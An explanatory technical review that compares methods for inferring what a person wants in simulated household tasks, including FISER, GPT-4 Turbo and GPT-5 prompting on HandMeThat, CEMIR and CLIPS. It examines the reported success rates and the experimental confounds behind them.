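This formula treats the thing and its destination as independent once Q and V are known, so when the evidence is mixed, it can give the highest score to a subgoal that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose the evidence supports three subgoals: all books inside the box (0.4), all plates inside the cabinet (0.3) and all ribbons inside the cabinet (0.3). The most probable thing is "book" (0.4) and the most probable destination is "cabinet" (0.6). Books inside the cabinet therefore gets the highest score (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), although it isn't one of the three subgoals.

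Wan and colleagues trained the FISER networks in two ways. In end-to-end training, a single network learns the actions and the intermediate answers together. In separate-stage training, one network of 3.0 million parameters learns to name the task, and another of 1.7 million learns to carry it out. The second network trains on correct tasks, but in the test it receives the first network's predictions.

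### Success by level

The table shows percentage success rates on version 2 of HandMeThat in the fully observable setting, averaged over three training runs. The robot had one attempt of four or five steps.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end training** | | | | |
| No intermediate step | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| FISER | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
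| FISER with subgoal | 61.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| **Separate stages** | | | | |
| FISER | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| FISER with subgoal | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

In the main result, FISER trained in separate stages does better than the plain network at all four levels, averaging 64.5% against 51.9%.

That comparison changes two things at once, though. If both networks train end to end, naming the task raises success by 18 points at Level 2 and 11 points at Level 3. At Level 4 it adds only 3 points, which is within the variation between runs, and at Level 1 it lowers success by about 3 points. Naming the task therefore helps most on requests that can be resolved from the goal, or from the goal and the wording together. The improvement on clear requests, from 77.7% to 89.0%, appears only with separate stages.

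Wan and colleagues suggest that choosing actions and inferring intentions need different internal representations, so learning both in one network lets the first interfere with the second. Simpler explanations are also possible. In the separate-stage version, the part that identifies the task trained for 40 passes through the data, while the end-to-end networks trained for 20. The action network was also always given the correct task during training, whereas the last layers of an end-to-end network may have received wrong guesses for much of theirs.

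The networks' accuracy in naming the object is harder to interpret. For FISER with separate stages, it is 93.4, 82.3, 76.5 and 68.1% at the four levels. At Level 3 the network apparently names the right object 76.5% of the time but succeeds only 52.3% of the time. This gap is puzzling because the request no longer matters once the object has been named. One guess is that the accuracy is an average over all the steps of an episode. The inputs include the robot's past actions, so naming the correct book is trivial after the robot has picked it up. In a delivery of four steps, two come after the pick-up. If the network is always right on those two, an average of 76.5% means about 53% on the first two, almost exactly the success rate. The same calculation fits less well at Level 2, where it gives 65% against a success rate of 74%. Still, it would be unwise to read these figures as the share of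 episodes in which the network worked out what the person wanted.

### The cost of inference on clear requests

Subgoal prediction is the part of FISER that comes closest to naming the person's goal. It lowers success on clear requests (Level 1) more consistently than it raises success at Level 4. With separate stages, Level 1 success falls from 89.0% to 72.0%, Levels 2 and 3 are unchanged, and Level 4 rises from 42.7% to 51.0%. With end-to-end training, Level 1 success falls by 13 points, and there is almost no gain at Level 4.

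If someone says "give me the book on the sofa" and there is only one book on the sofa, the robot needs no more information. Predicting a subgoal adds none and can mislead the robot if the prediction is wrong. At Level 1, the separate-stage network predicts the subgoal correctly only 74.4% of the time.

Wan and colleagues attribute the loss to limited capacity, because a network that has to predict the subgoal has less capacity left for planning actions. This makes sense for end-to-end training, but with separate stages a different network plans the actions, so errors passed from one stage to the next seem a better explanation. Only about 3% of the training episodes are at Level 1, so the network mostly learns from cases in which the words are not enough, and it may rely on the subgoal even when they are. The action network was trained only on correct subgoals, so its training never included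 a wrong subgoal alongside the right object.

At these rates, subgoal prediction helps overall only if requests like those at Level 4 are more than twice as common as clear ones. That seems unlikely in most homes, where people often say which cup they mean. A robot could avoid much of the loss by first counting the objects that fit the words, which requires no inference about the person. If only one object fits, the robot can skip the subgoal and fetch it. The FISER models have no such check and run every step on every request.

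### The same questions put to GPT-4 Turbo

Wan and colleagues wrote four prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, each building on the previous one. The basic prompt contains a description of the home, the person's actions and her request, with an instruction to list commands. The engineered prompt adds a list of all 25 possible goals, a reminder to open closed containers, and the dusty-document episode as a worked example. The FISER prompt starts with the question "Which object do you think the human is asking for?" and includes a written answer for the worked example: she has been handling documents, she wants a dusty one, and document 2 on the sofa is dusty. The fourth prompt begins with another question, "What is human doing?", and an instruction to name the most likely goal on the list. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo has to predict more than the small network, which names only the current subgoal.

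| Prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Engineered | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| FISER | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| FISER with goal question | 77 | 34 | 17 | 20 |

The results resemble those of the small network trained end to end. Asking about the object helps only with ambiguous requests, and adding a question about the goal makes little difference for either kind of request. Wan and colleagues write that naming the task improved success at all levels for both kinds of model, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 80% at Level 1, down from 82% with the engineered prompt.

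The samples were probably small. Wan and colleagues give a sample size, 100 episodes, only for their analysis of Level 2 failures. All sixteen scores in the table are whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 episodes per level but could also be due to rounding. If each level did have 100 episodes, the 36% at Level 2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 46%, and the 11-point gain over the engineered prompt could be chance. Across Levels 2 to 4, the question about the object raises the total from 47 successes in 300 episodes to 71, a difference much less likely to be chance. The small changes from the goal question could easily be chance.

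The prompts don't isolate the inference step either, because the FISER prompt also makes the model write more before it acts and adds a piece of sound reasoning to the worked example.

From these scores Wan and colleagues concluded that pretraining and domain-specific prompts were insufficient for such tasks. They reported that their network did about 70% better than the best prompts, averaging 64.5% against 37.8% for GPT-4 Turbo with the FISER prompt. But the network had trained on more than 100,000 episodes from the same simulator, while GPT-4 Turbo had a single example. The network also chose one command at a time from a list of those possible at that moment and received a report after each, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had to write the whole sequence in a single reply. The comparison is good evidence that a small specialised model could beat a general one from 2023 on the task it was trained for,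 but not strong evidence about language models in general. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues later gave the FISER prompt to GPT-5.

### Planning errors, redundant deliveries and a radish

Wan and colleagues sorted the Level 2 failures into three types. In a planning failure, the model went to a place where the object wasn't, left out a step or attempted an impossible action. In a redundant action, it handed over something that was already where it belonged or that the person had just put down. In a wrong intention failure, it chose an object the person didn't want.

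For GPT-4 Turbo, Wan and colleagues give the proportions in the conference version of their paper: 36% planning failures, 31% wrong intentions and 23% redundant actions. These seem to be shares of the failures. With 64 failures in 100 episodes, 36% would be about 23 episodes, which matches the planning failure rate of "around 20%" in the extended version and the 20% of Level 1 episodes that GPT-4 Turbo failed with the same prompt. (The three shares add up to only 90%, even though a single failure could count under more than one type.)

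The planning failures were avoidable. GP's inputs can be symbolic, so it doesn't have to be a language model, and Wan and colleagues mention ordinary planning algorithms as an option. If GPT-4 Turbo had only named the object and left the rest to a planner, it would have succeeded in at most about 59 of the 100 episodes. The remaining failures concern the person. Of these, the redundant actions are more surprising, because the prompt lists what she has just done, and an agent that knows she put a document in a box shouldn't take it out and hand it back to her.

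The small network made almost no planning errors or redundant deliveries. Most of its failures involved the wrong object. Part of this advantage comes from the list of possible commands, which prevents a network from attempting an impossible action.

One of the intentions GPT-4 Turbo wrongly inferred would be a fair guess in an ordinary kitchen. The person was handling soup, and the model fetched a radish because "radish is a component of some soups." HandMeThat counted this as a failure because none of its goals connects soup and radishes in this way. In version 2, nobody cooks, and a person who handles soup is moving it to the refrigerator, the cabinet or the table.

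The prompt included the full list of goals, so GPT-4 Turbo had the information it needed to rule out cooking. It relied on a general association about kitchens instead of the evidence about this household. A home robot could make the same mistake with a person who never puts radish in soup.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues removed some of the objects irrelevant to the person's goal from the description of the home. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in just under 85% of episodes when only relevant objects remained, but its success rate fell sharply as they added irrelevant objects back. The researchers take this as evidence that the model couldn't pick out the relevant parts of a long description.

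That may be true, but removing objects both shortened the text and revealed part of the answer, because the experimenters used the true goal to decide what to remove. In the dusty-document episode, removing a clean fish only shortens the description, while removing the dusty sock also eliminates a possible wrong answer. If all the irrelevant objects are removed, "the dusty one" hardly needs interpreting. Removing only objects that don't fit the request would show how much the length of the text matters by itself.

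### Did the inference step earn the gain?

Only the FISER networks learned from labels for the intermediate answers. For the robot's task, the label adds no new information, because it is the object that the expert picks up in the demonstration, and the plain network trained on the same demonstrations, including the command "pick up book 0". The label still helps by connecting that object to earlier commands. When both networks learn that the first command should be "move to sofa", the FISER network also learns that the reason is book 0.

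The subgoal label, by contrast, comes from the logical formula of the person's goal, which does not appear in the demonstrated commands. Any benefit from predicting subgoals could therefore come from this extra information as much as from the order of the reasoning.

Training a network on the task label while keeping the original request as an input to its last three layers would show how much the label alone contributes. This network might do better than FISER on clear requests, since it could still use the request when it predicted the wrong task.

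The comparison with people raises a separate doubt. The best FISER networks score 52.3% at Level 3 and 51.0% at Level 4, while the human participants scored 40% and 30%. These margins are uncertain because the human samples were probably very small. But Level 4 is supposed to contain requests that nobody can resolve from the available information, and even the plain network, which names no task or subgoal, scores 38.3% there.

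Wan and colleagues attribute the Level 4 result to a strong prior over human intentions that the network learned. Because HandMeThat's person is simulated, that prior can only reflect the program that generates her. A flatmate might guess that she would rather not walk to the refrigerator, but not that saving one step makes a request about 20 times as likely. A network trained on thousands of examples per goal can learn such regularities.

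Wan and colleagues also tested FISER on version 1 episodes, which gives some idea of how far its learning transfers. They kept only "bring me" requests and goals that occur in version 2, so the network had been trained on these kinds of goal but not on these episodes. Its scores at the four levels were 89.7, 63.0, 28.3 and 40.7%. Level 1 was unaffected, Level 2 dropped by 11 points, and Level 3 dropped by 24, from 52.3% to 28.3%.

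Version 1 lacks the stopping rules that make the person's next need easier to predict, so some of its episodes are harder or impossible. The network may also have come to depend on those rules. People's scores at Level 3 barely differ between the versions (36% and 40%). This suggests dependence, but only weakly, because their samples were small and their version 1 episodes covered more kinds of goal. Success at Level 4 hardly changes (40.7% compared with 42.7%). That would be expected if success there depends on how the simulated person phrases her requests, because both versions use the same formulas for her wording.

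### An earlier method with logical rules

Before FISER, the best published results for a trained system on HandMeThat came from *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration Through Logic-Guided Reasoning* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which also inferred the goal first. Its method used logical rules to connect a series of actions to a goal. In one example, a person who walks slowly into the bedroom, switches on the television and sits on the sofa wants to watch television.

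Each rule f receives a score, ξ_f, for how well it fits the person's latest action, the state of the home and her earlier actions. Training gives each rule a weight, α_f. The probability of a goal g depends on the weighted scores of the rules that lead to it:

P(g | evidence) ∝ exp(Σ α_f ξ_f)

If the rules for watching television add up to 2 and those for going to sleep add up to 0, television has a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The robot adopts the most probable goal and plans towards it, using a model of what the person is likely to do next. It updates its estimate as she continues to act. The rules are readable, so a user could see why the robot switched on the television. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to define the properties and relations that the rules use, and that the quality of the rules depends mainly on those definitions.

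The table compares success rates on version 1. The row with the true subgoal comes from Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum.

| | Home visible | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | partly | 25.5 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Seq2Seq, given the subgoal | partly | 22.0 | 15.7 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| Cao and colleagues | partly | 27.7 | 24.8 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| FISER, on selected episodes | fully | 89.7 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 |

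The logical rules add only 2 points over Seq2Seq at Level 1 but 14 to 17 at the other levels. This seems to be some independent support for inferring the goal, because the method has little in common with FISER. However, the system also beats Seq2Seq by 8 to 10 points at Levels 2 to 4 when Seq2Seq is given the true subgoal. Inferring the subgoal can't be better than being told it, so some of the advantage must come from elsewhere, probably from the hand-built structure.

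Its scores also vary surprisingly little with ambiguity. Success differs by only 6 points between Level 1 requests, which are unambiguous, and Level 4 requests, which can't be resolved. Cao and colleagues infer the goal using formulas that have no term for the wording of the request, and they mention language as a possible future addition. Similar scores at all four levels would be expected if their system made little use of what the person said.

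FISER's lead over this method is large but hard to interpret. FISER had the whole home in view, trained on the much larger version 2 and faced only tasks that involve moving things. Cao and colleagues allowed their system 40 steps, while FISER had four or five, but the extra steps probably made little difference because their system's successes took only about four moves. The largest gap, 62 points, is at Level 1, where neither system needs to infer a goal. At Level 3, which requires working out both the goal and the wording, the gap is 7 points.

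Wan and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the logical method has the possible goals built in by hand, covers only a small selection of them, and, at least during training, had access to every object in the home despite the "partially observable" label. These objections suggest that the older scores overstate the logical method's ability, but the two systems were not tested on the same episodes. Cao and colleagues had not released their code for HandMeThat when Wan and colleagues submitted their paper, so nobody outside the original team could run that test.

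## The same test with GPT-5 in 2026

In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues repeated the FISER prompting experiment with four other models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model. They wanted to know whether extra context could replace FISER's reasoning steps. Their alternative, CEMIR (Context-Enriched Multimodal Intent Recognition), adds a short narrative and a picture for every action the person has taken.

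A separate language model, Qwen3-8B, uses the episode's text to write the narrative, a literal description of the scene. An image generator, FLUX.1, then turns the description into a picture. For example, if the person opens a box and puts a document in it, the model under test receives the original text plus two descriptions and two pictures. This approach draws on computer scientist Patrick Winston's hypothesis that people gain much of their common sense by applying perception to imagined events as well as real ones.

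### Two methods, one set of scores

The researchers chose 400 version 2 episodes, four for each combination of the 25 goal templates and the four levels. Each prompt contained two solved episodes as examples. The model had one attempt of up to seven steps, and the researchers repeated the procedure three times. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
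|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | FISER | 81.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| | CEMIR | 83.0 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | FISER | 77.3 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| | CEMIR | 77.0 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | FISER | 63.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| | CEMIR | 58.3 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | FISER | 21.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| | CEMIR | 20.0 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

After a standard correction for the number of tests, none of the 16 comparisons between the methods shows a significant difference. The closest is GPT-5-mini at Level 3, where CEMIR did 3 points worse (p = 0.044 before the correction, 0.71 after). In 16 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one uncorrected p-value below 0.05 more than half the time.

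With GPT-5, CEMIR's advantage over all 400 episodes was 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 2.3), so the pictures and narratives can't have helped much on average. The interval for Level 2 alone is wider, about 5 points in either direction.

Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also tested the narratives and pictures separately, but only on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, because they lacked the computing resources to run the larger models again. Pictures alone made the largest difference, raising success at Level 2 from 6.0% to 13.3%, but the increase wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.07), and pictures alone lowered the scores at Levels 1 and 3. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B is also a poor subject for this test because it fails nearly four out of five requests even when they make clear which object to bring.

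### What a generated picture can't reveal

Bayes' rule explains why one might expect no gain. Let e be the text of an episode, x a picture generated from it, and G a possible goal. Then:

P(G | e, x) ∝ P(x | e, G) × P(G | e)

The image generator receives only a description of the text, not the person's goal, so the probability that it produces a given picture, P(x | e, G), is the same for every goal. That term therefore cancels out, leaving P(G | e), the probability of the goal before the picture existed.

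Unlike a generated picture, what a camera records can depend on the person's goal. Suppose someone who wants the mug glances at it with probability 0.6, and someone who wants the vase glances at the mug with probability 0.2. Footage of the glance then favours the mug by three to one. A generated picture might also show her looking at the mug, but only because the generator had to draw her looking somewhere.

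Real images do help with some indirect requests. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which tests models as robot planners, compares explicit requests with implicit ones such as "I'm thirsty". In an edition updated with 2026 models, GPT-5.4 scored 50.8 out of 100 on implicit requests with an image of the scene and 38.5 without one. On explicit requests, the image made almost no difference (74.6 with it and 74.9 without).

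But the argument from Bayes' rule applies only to an ideal reasoner that has already extracted everything from the text. Written reasoning adds no evidence either, yet it can help a language model use the evidence it has. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generated images improved text classification and answers to science questions. So it was reasonable to test whether images would help here, even though they couldn't contain new facts about the person.

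They can also contain false ones. Two annotators checked the narratives and pictures for 498 actions from 40 episodes and passed 94%. Most errors put an object's location or state at the wrong point in the sequence. With about 12 actions per episode, a 6% error rate would leave roughly half of all episodes with at least one error if the errors were independent. The annotators also ignored invented backgrounds and arrangements, which a model could mistake for something the person had done. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues think such errors are unlikely to explain the lack of a gain, and the consistency of the results across levels gives that view some support.

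### Why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo

More surprisingly, with Wan and colleagues' FISER prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 36%, 18% and 17% at Levels 2, 3 and 4, about twice as high as GPT-5. The two models scored almost the same at Level 1 (80% and 81%).

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Wan and colleagues used 100 episodes per level, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 71 of 300 ambiguous episodes, while GPT-5 averaged about 33 of 300. The step limit can't explain it, because GPT-5 had seven steps and GPT-4 Turbo had only four or five. But the two experiments differed in other ways.

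| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible goals | All 25 in the prompt | Not mentioned |
| Worked examples | One, the same every time, with written reasoning | Two, drawn at random |
| Episodes | Probably 100 per level, selection not described | 100 per level, spread evenly over the goal templates |
| Success | Achieving the robot's task | Identifying the exact target object |

A missing list of goals could explain GPT-5's scores on the ambiguous levels, because a model without the list has no way to identify the simulator's odder goals. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues write that they followed the original prompting protocol, but they describe the input as only the home, the person's actions and her request. GPT-5's scores (18, 8 and 7%) are also close to those of GPT-4 Turbo with the basic prompt (16, 5 and 9%), which had neither the list nor an example.

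However, many requests don't require the list. HandMeThat's hand-written heuristic succeeds in 64% of Level 2 episodes by guessing that the person wants more of the same. The heuristic has advantages that GPT-5 lacked, but it would still be surprising if GPT-5 missed such a simple pattern in most of those episodes. The missing list is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

The examples in the prompt may have made GPT-5's results worse. Wan and colleagues always used the dusty-document episode, which is at Level 2. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues drew their examples equally from all four levels, so about 44% of prompts would have included at least one Level 4 episode, where the correct answer can be arbitrary and so no help in learning to infer goals. They also don't specify whether the examples included reasoning or only the solution. If the examples included only solutions, GPT-5's prompt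 lacked the part of the original prompt that showed how to infer the person's intention.

Random selection also made the examples' subject matter unpredictable, but this probably matters less. Each episode has only about a 7% chance of sharing its goal template with one of the two examples, and the fixed example about documents would also seldom have matched.

The choice of episodes could also have lowered the scores. Taking an equal number of episodes from each goal template gives unusual combinations of goal and level as much weight as common ones. If Wan and colleagues sampled without balancing the templates, GPT-4 Turbo may have faced easier episodes, since many at Level 2 have simple goals. Neither paper gives scores by goal template, which would be needed to check this.

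The scoring rule is another possible cause. The simulator built by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum accepts any object that satisfies the hidden subgoal, whereas Hosseynzadeh and colleagues count a success only if the model identifies the recorded target object. If the subgoal is "a document" and two documents are still outside the box, a model that understands the request fails half the time under the stricter rule.

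This rule might also explain some of GPT-5's failures at Level 1, where a clear request such as "a book" can fit several books. But it may not explain the gap with GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues also define the robot's task as delivering a particular object, and they measured success at that task, so both models may have faced the same rule.

A comparison within the GPT-5 family suggests that the test conditions are at least partly responsible. GPT-5 beats GPT-5-mini by 4 points at Level 1 with the FISER prompt, but does no better at Levels 3 and 4. This pattern would make sense if both models lacked the same information or lost marks under the same rule. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the two models could also share a weakness.

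The two tests used different examples and step limits. GPT-5 may also have been tested without the goal list, on harder episodes and under stricter scoring, but the papers can't show how much any of these differences affected the results. Nobody ran GPT-5 and GPT-4 Turbo under the same conditions, so the results don't support the conclusion that GPT-5 is worse at inferring what people want. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues have published their code, so another team could run GPT-5 on the same 400 episodes with Wan and colleagues' full prompt and score the results under both rules.

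### The missing control

The study also can't show whether inferring the goal helps GPT-5, because it had no condition in which GPT-5 received the plain text and was told to act at once. CEMIR leaves out FISER's separate reasoning stages, but their equal scores don't show that those stages are useless. CEMIR also identifies the object and the goal, and it changes the input by using narratives. The narratives could have helped a little while the loss of the reasoning stages hurt by the same amount.

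Hosseynzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects would take a factorial design. The simplest one would test the original text and the enriched text, each with and without the reasoning stages, and the study includes two of those four conditions.

Even a direct prompt would be an imperfect control for GPT-5, because by default the model does hidden reasoning before it replies. It could still consider what the person was doing, even if it were told only to list its actions. A cleaner experiment would also vary how much reasoning the model may do and compare the prompts at each setting.

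### Telling current models to infer the intention first

In the closest direct test, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100 tasks with implicit requests. They compared two prompts, keeping the images and correct answers the same. In one prompt, they asked for the answer directly. In the other, they told the model to infer the person's intention, identify the relevant objects and work out the desired result before answering.

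| | Plans, direct | Plans, intention first | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, intention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.5 | 36.4 | 56.4 | 61.5 |

The 61 planning tasks are scored out of 100, and the 39 yes/no questions ask whether a step is complete. Stating the intention first made no consistent difference. Each 5-point change on the yes/no questions is a difference of two questions, and on most planning tasks both prompts led to the same score.

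Luo and colleagues conclude that these models are weak at connecting intentions to scenes and that a prompt can't fix this. Another possibility is that the models already infer the intention when asked for an answer directly, so the instruction adds little. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also tests a different skill from HandMeThat, because the models have to interpret an indirect request from a scene without a record of what the person has been doing.

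An earlier version of the intention-first prompt produced large differences in both directions because it told the model to end with a single action, which cut off longer plans and corrupted yes/no answers. Wording unrelated to inference was enough to create an apparent effect, which is another reason to interpret the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 cautiously.

Other experiments have found gains, but not by giving a reasoning model two prompts. In *IntentionVLA* (2025), researchers trained a robot model to infer the person's intention, and this step raised its success rate from 28.3% to 45%. *TaskGround* (2026) reports large gains from working out a task's structure before acting, especially for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. The two GPT models don't reason at length before answering unless prompted to, so an explicit step may help them more.

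The step may also help more when an agent has to search for information. *AURA* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested an agent built mainly on GPT-4o mini in a simulated town. Users asked it questions such as "where is Lin Wei?", when they might want to know whether she is free to talk. The agent first estimated this unstated need, then used the estimate to decide how many hidden facts to look up. This raised its score for meeting such needs by 0.07 over an agent without the step. There was no gain when the facts were already in the prompt or when no tool could retrieve them.

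GPT-5's HandMeThat prompt already described every object in the home. If the same pattern holds for household requests, guessing the goal is more likely to help in the partially observable setting, where the robot could use its guess to choose which cupboard to open.

Nobody appears to have published HandMeThat results for a model newer than GPT-5, which was more than a year old when the study came out. On the implicit requests in RoboBench's main test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.9 and GPT-5 54.7. But GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 50.8, so a company's newer models don't always do better on such requests.

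## CLIPS and BALI: weighing several possible goals

A FISER agent picks one object before it plans, so if it guesses wrong, it delivers the wrong object. CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) instead assigns a probability to every goal on a list and considers them all when it acts. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tests it in a simulated household and in a puzzle game with locked doors. BALI, a method from December 2025, also considers several goals, but it starts without a list and can ask questions.

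### One plan for the person and the robot

CLIPS models the person as planning for both herself and the robot. If she wants to lay the table for three, she works out a joint policy, π, which specifies how likely she and the robot are to take each action in any situation. She then does her part and expects the robot to do the rest. Because both are supposed to follow one plan, CLIPS doesn't need the ten rounds of mutual reasoning that HandMeThat uses to model its speaker.

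As in Baker and colleagues' mazes, cheap actions are more likely than expensive ones:

P(aʰ, aʳ | s, π) ∝ exp[−β Q̂(s, aʰ, aʳ)]

The person's action is aʰ, the robot's is aʳ, and s is the current state of the home. Q̂ estimates the total cost of reaching the goal if they take these actions now and then follow the plan. CLIPS considers 33 values of β, the reliability parameter, rather than assuming one. If the person wanders around the kitchen, CLIPS gives more weight to low values of β and treats her later steps as weaker evidence.

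In the model, her requests come from the same plan. She looks a few steps ahead, keeps the steps worth mentioning (in the household, fetching things), picks some of them at random and puts them into words. Because the choice is random, a request may mention only part of what she needs.

A language model handles only the wording. It receives a command in a formal notation, equivalent to "you fetch a fork and a knife", along with a dozen examples of commands and matching sentences. It then gives the probability of the words she actually used. CLIPS adds up the results for every command c that the plan could have produced:

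P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

CLIPS therefore never uses the language model to guess the goal. For the household tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used OpenAI's davinci-002, a base model without chat training, because base models spread their probabilities more widely than chat-trained ones.

The posterior combines her actions and her words:

P(g, π | observations) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ₜ P(uₜ, dₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜʰ | sₜ, π)

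The goal is g, and dₜ records whether she speaks at time t. All goals start with the same probability, and each action or request then updates their weights as in the kettle example. (The full formula also has a term for how the home responds to their actions, but it is the same for every goal and cancels out.)

### Why the robot's own inaction isn't evidence

The formula includes the person's actions but deliberately omits the robot's, even though the joint plan covers both. Suppose the robot stands by while the person puts out plates, and she wants either plates alone or plates and cutlery. If she wanted cutlery, the joint plan would probably have the robot fetching forks by now, so an idle turn might have a probability of 0.2, compared with perhaps 0.6 if she wanted only plates. A robot that counted its own behaviour as evidence would favour plates alone by 27 to one after three idle turns.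 It would conclude that she didn't need help, keep waiting, and become more certain with every turn.

But the robot waited because it didn't know the goal, so its waiting isn't evidence of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the *do*-operator, computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an action imposed on a system from outside. The robot's actions still change the state of the home, but not the robot's beliefs about her goal. Earlier models of cooperation didn't make this distinction.

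### Three plates, then forks and knives

In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. The robot's list has twelve possible goals: plates, plates with forks and knives, or plates with forks, knives and bowls, each for one to four people.

The likelihoods below are invented, but the calculation follows CLIPS. A third plate is a wasted step if the table is for two, so each surplus plate multiplies the likelihood by 0.05. The three plates are equally likely whether the table is for three or four. If she wants cutlery for two or three, she says "the forks and knives" with probability 0.4. If the table is for four, she still needs a plate and might have mentioned it, so the probability is 0.1. If she also wants bowls, she might have asked for those instead, which halves both probabilities. She wouldn't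 use these words if she wanted only plates, or one fork and one knife.

| Goal | Three plates | Her words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, cutlery | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Two people, cutlery and bowls | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Three people, cutlery | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Three people, cutlery and bowls | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Four people, cutlery | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
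| Four people, cutlery and bowls | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The two goals that involve three people have a combined probability of 0.77, so the robot should bring three forks and three knives. From the wording alone, two and three people would be equally probable, at 0.44 each, and four would be less likely. The plates then make two unlikely.

Much of this inference is built into the list. Every goal with cutlery has the same number of plates, forks and knives, so the robot needs no separate knowledge that each diner needs one fork. If she wanted three plates but only two sets of cutlery, because the third plate was for a toddler who eats with a spoon, CLIPS could not represent her goal.

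### Acting while two goals remain likely

The robot still doesn't know whether she wants bowls, but this needn't delay it. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

aʳ = argmin Σᵢ wᵢ × Q̂ᵢ(s, aʰ, aʳ)

For each possible action, it multiplies the cost of reaching each candidate goal i after that action by the goal's posterior weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the smallest total.

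Consider only the two goals for three people, which then have weights of 2/3 (cutlery) and 1/3 (cutlery and bowls). If each object takes one step to fetch, six steps remain for cutlery alone and nine with bowls. Fetching a fork helps with both goals:

fork first: 1 + (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 8) = 7

bowl first: 1 + (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 8) ≈ 7.67

The robot fetches the fork, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the cutlery. By the time the robot has to decide about the bowls, she may have taken one out herself.

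The rule can also keep the less likely goal within reach. In one problem from the puzzle game, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. The first is on the quickest route to the blue gem, her most likely goal according to CLIPS, but using the key there would put the green gem out of reach. The second leads to both gems, and CLIPS opens that one. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a version that draws one goal at random from the posterior and pursues it, it opened the first door 66% of the time.

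However, the rule assigns no value to gaining information, because each Q̂ᵢ assumes that both parties will follow the plan for goal i from the next step onwards, as if the robot were about to learn what she wants. A question would therefore always look like a wasted step. CLIPS can't ask questions anyway, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a version that could ask them would have to plan ahead for what it might learn.

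### Results in the simulated household

The household test uses VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic tasks. It has 25 problems, each with 6 to 12 possible goals. The goals involve preparing salads and stews, setting tables, and serving drinks with snacks. Requests leave open how many objects the person wants, as with the forks, or which kind ("I need the veggies for the stew"). In ten problems the person makes more than one request.

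In the table below, precision is the share of the robot's help that was part of the best way of helping, and recall is the share of that best help the robot gave. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| | Probability of the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
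| CLIPS, one goal drawn at random | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

CLIPS had perfect recall and a precision of 0.87, meaning it brought everything the person needed and some things she didn't. The cost rule allows this because it counts only the step taken to fetch an unwanted bowl, not her annoyance or the work of putting the bowl away.

The literal listener uses a language model to score how well commands fit the words, then carries out one of them. It has the location of everything, but it doesn't use the person's earlier actions and has no list of goals. Its results therefore reflect the combined disadvantages of reading requests literally and having less information.

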